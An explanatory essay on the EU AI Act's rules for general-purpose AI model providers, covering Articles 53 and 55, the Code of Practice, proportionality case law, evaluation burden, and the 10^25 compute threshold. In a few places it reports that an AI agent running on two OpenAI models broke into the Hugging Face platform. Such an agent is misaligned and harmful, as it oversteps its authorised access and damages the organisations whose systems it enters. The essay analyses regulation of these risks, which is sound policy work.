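# Can the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models be made proportionate without weakening their safety and security duties?

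## What does the AI Act require of companies that build general-purpose AI models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the law concerns uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It leaves AI systems outside these categories unregulated, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, still cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that they make up 85% of all AI systems.

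One chapter of the AI Act works differently, placing duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, whatever the models are eventually used for. These are the large language models and similar software on which chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run. The Commission has had the power to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026. Companies, lawmakers and safety groups disagree about whether its requirements are too heavy, too loose, or both.

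### Models and systems

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system, or working product, only when further parts such as a user interface are added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as an architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It defines a system as the model plus additional components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In early 2023, for example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, the service the public used to put questions to it, was a system. An AI agent, which is software that takes actions as well as giving answers, is normally a system with a general-purpose model inside it, so the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply.

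The boundary between models and systems is not always clear. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". Sun and colleagues searched academic papers and regulatory documents and found about half as many definitions of models as of systems. They cite Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3.5. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but may well have left the data in the model.

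Article 3(63) of the Act calls a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The Act regulates these models as well as the products, partly because downstream companies need information about the models they use. A firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on somebody else's model will be responsible for that tool under the high-risk rules, but it did not train the model and cannot find out on its own what went into it. The European Commission lists this need for information first in its *General FAQ*, followed by copyright, because developers train these models on vast amounts of material that may include protected works.

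The Commission's remaining reason is systemic risk, which is the basis for the heavier duties. The most capable models may cause large-scale harm in ways that nobody planned as a "use". Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI development platform, in July 2026. A law limited to listed uses such as hiring or credit scoring would hardly have covered this incident.

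The duties for models fall only on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. Buying chatbot licences for staff does not make an employer a provider. A Californian company that lets European customers use its model over the internet does count as a provider, and it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Even a model that a company keeps in-house can count as on the market, at least where the company needs it to provide a service to third parties in the EU or where its use affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models that serve only scientific research.

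### The duties of every provider

Article 53 sets out four duties, and they are mostly about information.

The provider must keep technical documentation on the model and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumed.

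The provider must also offer a separate set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their own products, without waiting for an official request. These documents must be good enough for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. They cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the form of its inputs and outputs, what a company needs to integrate it, and some information about the training data. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

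A provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 EU directive lets rightholders opt their works out of automated text and data mining, and the policy must cover how the provider will detect and respect those opt-outs. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows no changes to these rules from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation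 that amended the Act that month.

None of these four duties sets a safety standard. A provider could document a dangerous model accurately, pass the documents on, respect every copyright reservation and comply fully with Article 53.

### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 sets out safety duties that apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives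 examples of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

On top of everything in Article 53, *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
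- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties would fit on a page, and they are nearly all of the EU's safety law for frontier models. They do not specify which tests a company must run or how many, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days "undue delay" allows. Legislators had good reason to choose words like "adequate" and "state of the art", because the technology changes every few months and what these words require can change with practice. But neither a company nor a regulator can tell from the text of Article 55 when the company has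 done enough.

The Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply. A provider can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) replaces it. The provider can instead follow such a standard, and the law then presumes that it meets the obligations the standard covers. Or it can show the Commission its own "alternative adequate means of compliance".

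### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after hearing from about 1,000 stakeholders, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, describes how the small number of companies under Article 55 should manage systemic risks. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in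 other ways. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### Who enforces the rules, and since when

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, and the Commission adopts decisions and imposes fines. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Office supervises some, mainly those from companies that also built the underlying model. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's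 work.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that came onto the market on or after that date. For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaching them. The AI Office said it would treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. During that year it held "technical compliance dialogues", which were meetings with providers about how each company assesses and reduces risk.

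Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes dialogue as its first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

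On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler had found the supervision very cooperative until then. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had used the year to prepare their documents and had either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

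Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For now, the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training, which uses most of the computing power) as one model. A release with a new name in 2026 may therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025, and its provider may still have until the 2027 deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this is the case, because it can depend on training details that companies do not publish.

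The rules for high-risk systems were delayed in 2026 and apply later, from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*.

### What the dispute is about

Much of industry holds that the duties are too heavy. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, took this position on the day the Code appeared. Its *AI Act* (2025) called the Code a "disproportionate burden" and its safety measures "overly prescriptive", citing external evaluations as an example, and argued that key measures go beyond what the Act requires. The complaint is more about the Code than the law, and it is weaker because no company has to sign the Code. It is still partly valid, because a company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can be less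 certain that the Commission will agree.

BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, raised a different complaint when the Commission consulted on draft rules for evaluations and fines: a company under investigation could not defend itself properly. Companies could answer the Commission's findings only in writing, BSA objected, with no oral hearing or independent hearing officer, although both are standard when the Commission enforces competition law. BSA also thought the Commission's proposed access to models was far too broad. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), gives a company at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings and still provides for the reply in writing. One can accept the complaint about procedure without thinking the safety duties themselves are excessive.

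Other critics argue that the rules are already too lenient. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the third draft of the Code made it "entirely voluntary" for providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which the lawmakers had never intended. The final Code came four months later, so the letter shows what they feared but doesn't establish what companies may now leave out. The Act does support their objection, because its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and security. The objection is also compatible with the industry's complaint about cost, since a company can spend a great deal on evaluations and paperwork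 and still be free to choose which risks it looks for.

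## When is a safety duty proportionate under EU law?

CCIA Europe called the Code a "disproportionate burden". The word "disproportionate" has a fixed meaning in EU law and several looser ones in EU politics. Four of these meanings appear in the debate over general-purpose models, and people often shift from one to another.

In EU law, proportionality is a limit on the EU itself. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places a similar limit on any measure that restricts a Charter right, and companies hold some of these rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The EDPS (2019), the EU's data protection supervisor, describes proportionality under the Charter as a "fact-based" concept that needs case-by-case assessment. Petersen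 and Chatziathanasiou, in *Balancing Competences*, read Article 5(4) mainly as a safeguard for the autonomy of member states, whereas the Charter protects whoever holds the right.

People also call a law proportionate when its duties grow with the risk. The AI Act does this by applying the safety duties of Article 55 only to systemic-risk models. Others use the word to mean relief for small and medium-sized enterprises, such as the simplified ways of complying that the Act's preamble recommends. Finally, the Act requires fines to be proportionate, which concerns the size of a penalty once a company has broken a rule.

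These meanings can conflict. If a start-up with forty employees builds a model that can help design a pathogen, relief by size favours lighter duties, while scaling by risk favours the full set. A fine can be excessive even when the duty it enforces is reasonable. A law that sorts models into clear tiers may still demand too much within one of them. Only the limit in the treaty and the Charter gives a court grounds to strike down a safety duty.

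### The three-part test

A measure is proportionate under EU law if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how these conditions apply to model testing. A measure is suitable if it consistently serves a legitimate aim and has at least a minimal effect, necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Suppose the Commission wants outside experts to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Requiring the tests is suitable if they yield real information about that danger, necessary if no less burdensome test would yield as much, and balanced unless the burden clearly outweighs the value of that information.

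A company that proposes a cheaper measure shows that the existing one is unnecessary only if the cheaper measure is "equally effective", meaning that it protects people just as well. If it protects them somewhat less, the company must instead argue about balance and show that the existing measure's burden is clearly excessive. Complaints about cost often don't address whether the alternative is equally effective, but a high cost does not by itself make a duty unnecessary.

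EU courts do not always list all three conditions. In a 2019 judgment on firearms, the Court of Justice of the EU mentioned two: the means must be appropriate for the aim and must not go beyond what is necessary. In *Nouryon Functional Chemicals BV and Others v European Chemicals Agency* (2025), the General Court of the EU, a lower court, also included balance, saying that the disadvantages of a measure must not be disproportionate to its aims. Balance is the least settled part of the test, and most of the hard choices about AI evaluations are questions of balance.

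### Why courts give the Commission room

In the firearms case, the Czech Republic challenged a directive that banned certain semi-automatic weapons. It argued that the EU had carried out no impact assessment, and that only one offence in the country in ten years, an unintentional one, had involved a newly banned weapon. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument. Where legislators make political, economic and social choices that call for complex assessments, the judges intervene only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim, and do not ask whether it was the best one available.

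That is a low bar, but legislators can still fail to meet it. They must rely on objective criteria and consider whether their aims justify even substantial economic harm to some businesses. A protocol to the treaties also requires draft laws to take account of the need to keep burdens on business as small as possible and proportionate to the objective. If somebody challenges a law in court, the institutions must be able to set out the basic facts on which they acted. They could do so in the firearms case because the Commission had an evaluation of the old directive and nine further studies.

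A similar challenge to Article 55 itself would probably fail. Challengers could point out that the impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not examine the chapter on general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations. But the firearms judgment allows legislators to do without an impact assessment if their situation requires it and they have enough information from other sources. Judges also consider what legislators knew when they adopted the law, not what has come to light since.

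The more realistic disputes concern how the Commission uses its powers, for example when it demands a particular evaluation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). A German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and claimed an exemption from customs duty for scientific instruments. The Commission refused because, it said, Philips made an equivalent instrument in Europe. The Court accepted that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations, but held that this freedom makes procedural rights even more important. The Commission must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons.

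The Commission lost on all three counts. It had always followed its group of experts because it had no other information, yet nothing showed that these experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope. The university had no chance to put its case to the experts. The reasons in the decision merely repeated the wording of an earlier decision. The AI Office could make the same mistakes if it relies on outside evaluators to judge a model.

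Later cases on the European Central Bank (ECB) follow the same pattern. In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU reviewed a plan to buy government bonds during the euro crisis. It allowed the central banks broad discretion because the plan required technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. Disagreement with the ECB's economic analysis did not by itself make the plan unlawful, since monetary policy is usually controversial. The Court could require only that the bank use its expertise "with all care and accuracy". Forecasts about AI risk are at least as controversial, so the Commission could expect similar treatment.

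The *Weiss* judgment of 2018 concerned a larger bond programme. Budinská and van Wamel (2020), in *ECJ's Weiss and the Bundesverfassungsgericht's PSPP*, trace how the Court applied the conditions. It found no manifest error in the ECB's view that buying bonds would help raise inflation to the target. It saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well. In assessing balance, it looked mainly at the risk of losses, which the ECB had taken steps to contain. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow this ruling. In its view, the Court of Justice had made the review meaningless by never weighing the programme's benefits against its wider effects on economic policy. The German judges wanted a new assessment from the ECB, with understandable reasons.

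The German ruling is not EU law, and the Court of Justice considers itself the final authority on such questions, but the criticism of the Court's method is still fair. Mendes (2016) similarly observes that EU courts look closely at how the Commission carries out technical assessments but arguably do not review the public-interest judgment behind them. A company contesting an evaluation would therefore do better to argue that the Commission ignored evidence or gave poor reasons than that it struck the wrong balance.

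Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Judges who review a testing protocol two years later have less technical knowledge than the people who chose it, and they know how things turned out. Mougan and colleagues write that regulators have some discretion when a decision needs a complex, evidence-based assessment that a court would be no better placed to repeat in hindsight. The drawback is that a regulator can misjudge the balance without acting unlawfully.

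Proportionality limits an agency less when the law itself specifies the required test. In *Nouryon*, four chemical companies objected when the European Chemicals Agency required a large reproductive toxicity study on rats. They wanted to start with a smaller screening study. The General Court of the EU rejected their argument. Under the EU's chemicals law, the large study becomes compulsory once earlier studies raise a concern about reproductive toxicity, unless an exception applies. The agency could judge whether there was a concern, but if there was, it had to require the study. It did not have to consider whether the study was the most appropriate one, or accept a step-by-step approach. The companies had not argued that the chemicals law itself was disproportionate.

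Article 55 does not name a specific test, so anyone who insists on one has to justify that choice. Companies dislike this vagueness, but it also lets them argue that a lighter test would be enough in their case. A list of compulsory tests in the Act would give them more certainty but much less room to make that argument.

### What precaution adds

The balancing step requires an estimate of a measure's benefits. For the worst systemic risks, nobody can estimate these with much confidence, because the events are rare or have never happened. In such situations, the precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act before they are certain of a danger.

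Before relying on the precautionary principle, an authority must identify the possible harm to health and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable scientific data and the latest international research. EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, quotes this requirement from the Court's judgment in *Afton Chemical*, a 2010 case about limits on a metallic fuel additive. If the risk remains uncertain after the assessment, but real harm is likely should it materialise, the authority may restrict the product. General unease about powerful AI would not meet this requirement, but an account of how a model's capability could lead to a particular harm, backed by the best available evidence, might well meet it.

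The precautionary principle mainly affects how a duty's benefits are weighed against its burdens. A company cannot defeat a duty simply by pointing out that its benefit is unproven, if that is because the science is not yet settled. The principle does not change the necessity condition, so if two tests are equally informative, the regulator must still choose the cheaper one.

Evaluations also matter because they produce the data that a precautionary decision needs. A demand to test a model is easier to justify on thin evidence than a demand to withdraw it. Mougan and colleagues go further and give "considerable weight" to continuing evaluations until there is adequate confidence in the risk estimate. But another test is always possible, and nobody has defined "adequate confidence", so a nervous regulator could use precaution to justify endless testing. Whether this happens depends on how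 seriously the regulator takes the burden that testing imposes.

### How much an evaluation is worth, and what it costs

The paper by Mougan and colleagues, published in the journal *Science* in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the legal test into a method for AI evaluations. It followed workshops that the AI Office convened. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The others come from universities, research institutes and organisations that evaluate AI. The Commission states that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper does not commit the AI Office.

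Officials who may one day demand evaluations have helped write the method for judging whether such demands are reasonable. The parts of the method that rely on the regulator's judgment therefore deserve close scrutiny. But the method would also constrain officials, because anyone who ordered an expensive test would have to explain why a cheaper one was not good enough.

Mougan and colleagues measure the effectiveness of an evaluation by its informational value, meaning how much it tells us about the risk it is supposed to assess. An evaluation has to take account of how people will get access to the model and of the steps between a model's output and actual harm. The authors propose four criteria:

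- *Realistic*: the evaluation reflects real conditions. A test for cyberattacks, for instance, should include noisy inputs, incomplete information and the human factor.
- *Sensitive*: it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes shows little, and so does one that is too hard for any model to make visible progress on.
- *Specific*: it has a close enough tie to the risk in question, for example because it measures an ability that an attacker would need.
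- *Rigorous*: it follows measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the paper leaves the required level to case-by-case decisions made with advice from scientists. Sensitivity depends on the models as well as on the evaluation, so an evaluation that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be useless next year, when all the new models pass. A rule that still required it would then fail the suitability test, and dropping the requirement would not reduce protection.

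The paper distinguishes two kinds of burden, intrusiveness and resources. An evaluation may intrude by requiring access to sensitive parts of a model, interrupting its deployment or disturbing its users. The resources include the work of designing a test and fitting it into the provider's infrastructure, as well as the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. A single figure in euros would miss much of this, because a test that costs little to run may still require a company to open up a closely guarded part of its model.

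Whether an evaluation is necessary depends on how it compares with others. The paper plots evaluations on a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each evaluation method is a curve, because testers can run the same method with more or fewer samples, or with better or worse supporting software. Each point on the curve is one particular evaluation. If *E* stands for effectiveness and *B* for burden, an evaluation *x* is suitable when *E(x)* reaches a set minimum. It is necessary when there is no other evaluation *y* with *E(y)* ≥ *E(x)* and *B(y)* < *B(x)*. The evaluations that meet this condition form a Pareto frontier, where lowering the burden always means losing some effectiveness.

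Suppose one test takes two weeks and a second takes five weeks but reveals nothing more. The second test is off the frontier, so a regulator may not require it. If a third test also takes five weeks but reveals more than the first, both the first and third are on the frontier, and the necessity condition gives no basis for choosing between them.

An extremely demanding evaluation can therefore count as "necessary" simply because no less demanding one provides as much information, even if nobody needs that much. Deciding how much information is enough belongs to the balancing step. That decision matters most to companies, but judges are most reluctant to intervene at this step.

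The paper names two considerations for that decision. The first is the model's risk profile, meaning the latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much confidence that estimate deserves. Before any estimate exists, the regulator can use early signs such as the training data, the development techniques, the number of potential users or whether the model is open-source. The second is the provider's capacity. The same test is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one, so size can still count towards relief, as one factor among several. The paper also considers how far a constraint is "self-inflicted". For example, a company that schedules its launch three days after training ends has little basis for objecting that a one-week evaluation delays it.

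They then suggest that evaluators work in tiers, starting with cheap and unobtrusive methods such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails even the simplified tasks, it is unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and testing can stop. If the results are inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of higher risk, the evaluators move on to realistic tasks, longer runs and access to tools. They continue until they are confident enough in their estimate.

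This seems sensible, and it would spare many models the most expensive tests, but it depends on the failures being genuine. A model can also fail because testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and testers are likely to economise on both in a cheap first round. Under the proposal, the model must fail "convincingly and unambiguously". That is the right standard, but checking whether a failure meets it also takes work.

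### The cyber example

Mougan and colleagues apply their method to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluation methods, all of which test a model on tasks it works through step by step in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the lightest method. It is self-contained and cheap to set up and run. Testers plant flaws in software and give the model the segments of code that contain them. Real attackers don't get this help, so a model's success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one in a large codebase.

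BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work. Its tasks cover more stages of an attack, so the results show how far a model gets and where it fails. This also makes scores near zero or full marks less likely. But testers have to set up and coordinate several systems, and each run takes more computing power.

CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities, and it tests the whole path from discovery to exploitation. Having more cases of the same task makes its results more statistically reliable. It also appears to be the most expensive of the three.

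HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all provisionally pass the test of suitability. They are specific and realistic enough for the scenario, and the paper reports no early evidence that they lack sensitivity or rigour. None covers all cyber misuse, and they leave out the breaking of encryption, for example. All three are also necessary in the thin sense that each can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default and turn to BountyBench or CyberGym when there are signs of higher risk. The paper goes no further, because a real decision would need all the evidence about a particular model.

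The example clarifies the method but does not show that it works. The paper gives no costs or scores, so it describes the frontier without measuring it. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval, which the paper does not present favourably. Moreover, most of the savings from tiering would come from weaker models. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a regulator would have reason to begin with the demanding tests for any model as capable as the two involved. Providers under Article 55 build the most capable models, so the cheap first tier may change little for many of them in this area. It could help them more with other risks, where their models still fail simple tests.

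The paper acknowledges that nobody has determined how much informational value an evaluation needs before it counts as suitable. Nor is there an accepted way to decide whether two evaluations are equally effective, since one may be more realistic and the other more rigorous, and both give uncertain results. The paper proposes using a set of measures instead of a single score, with a value judgment where the evidence is insufficient. Researchers must also find ways to make evaluations cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. As a first step, the paper recommends that anyone who develops an evaluation document its burden and effectiveness and compare them with those of the alternatives.

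### A working test for a weakened duty

Mougan and colleagues' method covers only evaluations, which are one part of Article 55, but the idea behind the necessity condition extends to the rest. A change to the rules that lowers the burden preserves protection if neither knowledge of the risk nor the strength of mitigation falls, and weakens the duty if either does.

Knowledge here means what the provider and the AI Office can find out in time to act on it. Evaluations and incident reports mainly provide knowledge, while safeguards against misuse and model theft mainly provide mitigation. Letting a provider file one document instead of two with the same content reduces its burden without reducing knowledge or mitigation. But allowing six more months to report a serious incident would weaken the duty, because the AI Office would learn the same facts too late to do much about them.

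Weakening a safety duty may be lawful, and it may be justified when the saving is very large and the loss of safety very small. But its supporters should then defend the change as a trade of some safety for lower costs, not as simplification.

The proportionality test is harder to apply when people disagree about what an evaluation reveals, as they often do. Suppose a provider pays outside specialists for six weeks of cyber testing on each new systemic-risk model, and wants to replace them with an automated benchmark of 30 tasks that runs over a weekend. Both methods indicated low risk on its last three models. The switch would clearly reduce the provider's burden, but it is unclear whether the benchmark would reveal less about a new model's risks.

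The past agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two tests will agree about a model that can do very little and may disagree only about a more capable one. The benchmark is also small. If a model solves none of 30 representative tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. With 300 tasks and no successes, the upper limit drops to about 1%, and the attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts drops to about 10%. The provider can easily fix the sample size by adding tasks, but this would not fix a lack of realism, because more automated tasks would not show what a skilled person could achieve with the model.

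When a provider replaces one evaluation with another, Mougan and colleagues would ask whether the remaining difference between them matters for the particular risk and model. Precaution suggests that the treatment of any doubt should depend on how dangerous the model might be. If other evidence puts the model far below the level at which it could help a serious attacker, the AI Office can reasonably accept the benchmark. If the model is close to that level or above it, the replacement should count as weakening until somebody has properly compared the two methods. If every doubt counted as weakening, no provider could ever replace an evaluation, because no two measure exactly the same thing. It would be worse to treat every doubt as harmless, since providers could then drop tests that are useful only when a dangerous model comes along.

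The provider could make that comparison by using both the benchmark and the specialists' six weeks of work on its next capable model. This would increase the burden once but might reduce it for years. If the specialists find attacks that the benchmark missed, dropping their work would weaken the duty, however much money it saved. But if they cannot connect their findings to any plausible attack, their work fails the test of suitability, and the provider can drop it without any loss of protection.

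## Which models and companies should carry the heavier duties?

The provider in that example has to choose between a weekend benchmark and six weeks of specialist testing only because its model falls under Article 55. If the model fell just outside the systemic-risk class, the Act's rules for models would not require any cyber testing. For most companies, where the Act sets the boundary of that class matters more than the details of the duties that apply within it.

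### How a model enters the class

Only a general-purpose model can enter the class. Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Models that don't meet the criterion still count if they are general in practice. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

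Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before the model exists, but a company can estimate how much computing power its training will use. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission concedes that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

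Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing power threshold or learning that they will. They reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking their use for as long as they develop the model.

For many large language models, a simple approximation gives the figure:

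*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations in the training run, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed. The factor of six counts roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

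The smaller model could already be above the threshold, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% and the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The legal total also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples that developers discard. Another 10^24 operations, about 11% more, would bring the smaller model's estimate to the threshold. The larger model would remain above the threshold even if its true figure were 30% lower than estimated.

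### Leaving the class, and entering by designation

Under Article 52, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. It can use benchmark results, forecasts and technical details to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Or it can accept that the model has them but argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risk. Good safeguards are not enough for an exception because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and Article 55 requires the safeguards anyway.

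The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is reasonable in so far as the company knows things about its model that the Commission does not. It is harder on a company wrongly caught by the threshold, because the duties continue while the Commission decides, and the guidelines set no deadline. The Commission must give reasons for rejecting the arguments, and must first send the company a draft decision and let it see the file. These safeguards are close to those the Court of Justice demanded in the microscope case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

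The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, autonomy and reach. One measure of reach is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the Act does not explain how to weigh these criteria. The duties apply once the Commission has informed the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. If a provider should have notified the Commission of its model but did not, its duties instead date from the moment the model met the condition, and it also risks a fine.

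The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks by a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

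A small model that cannot write text can still be dangerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines, but someone might also use it to make a pathogen more harmful or harder to detect. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's interface, which filters requests for safety.

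Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with seven steps from intending a biological attack to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. These judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also treat obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these problems may be what stops most attackers. The paper cites other researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. It makes a plausible case for testing ESM3 but a much weaker one for concluding that the model is dangerous.

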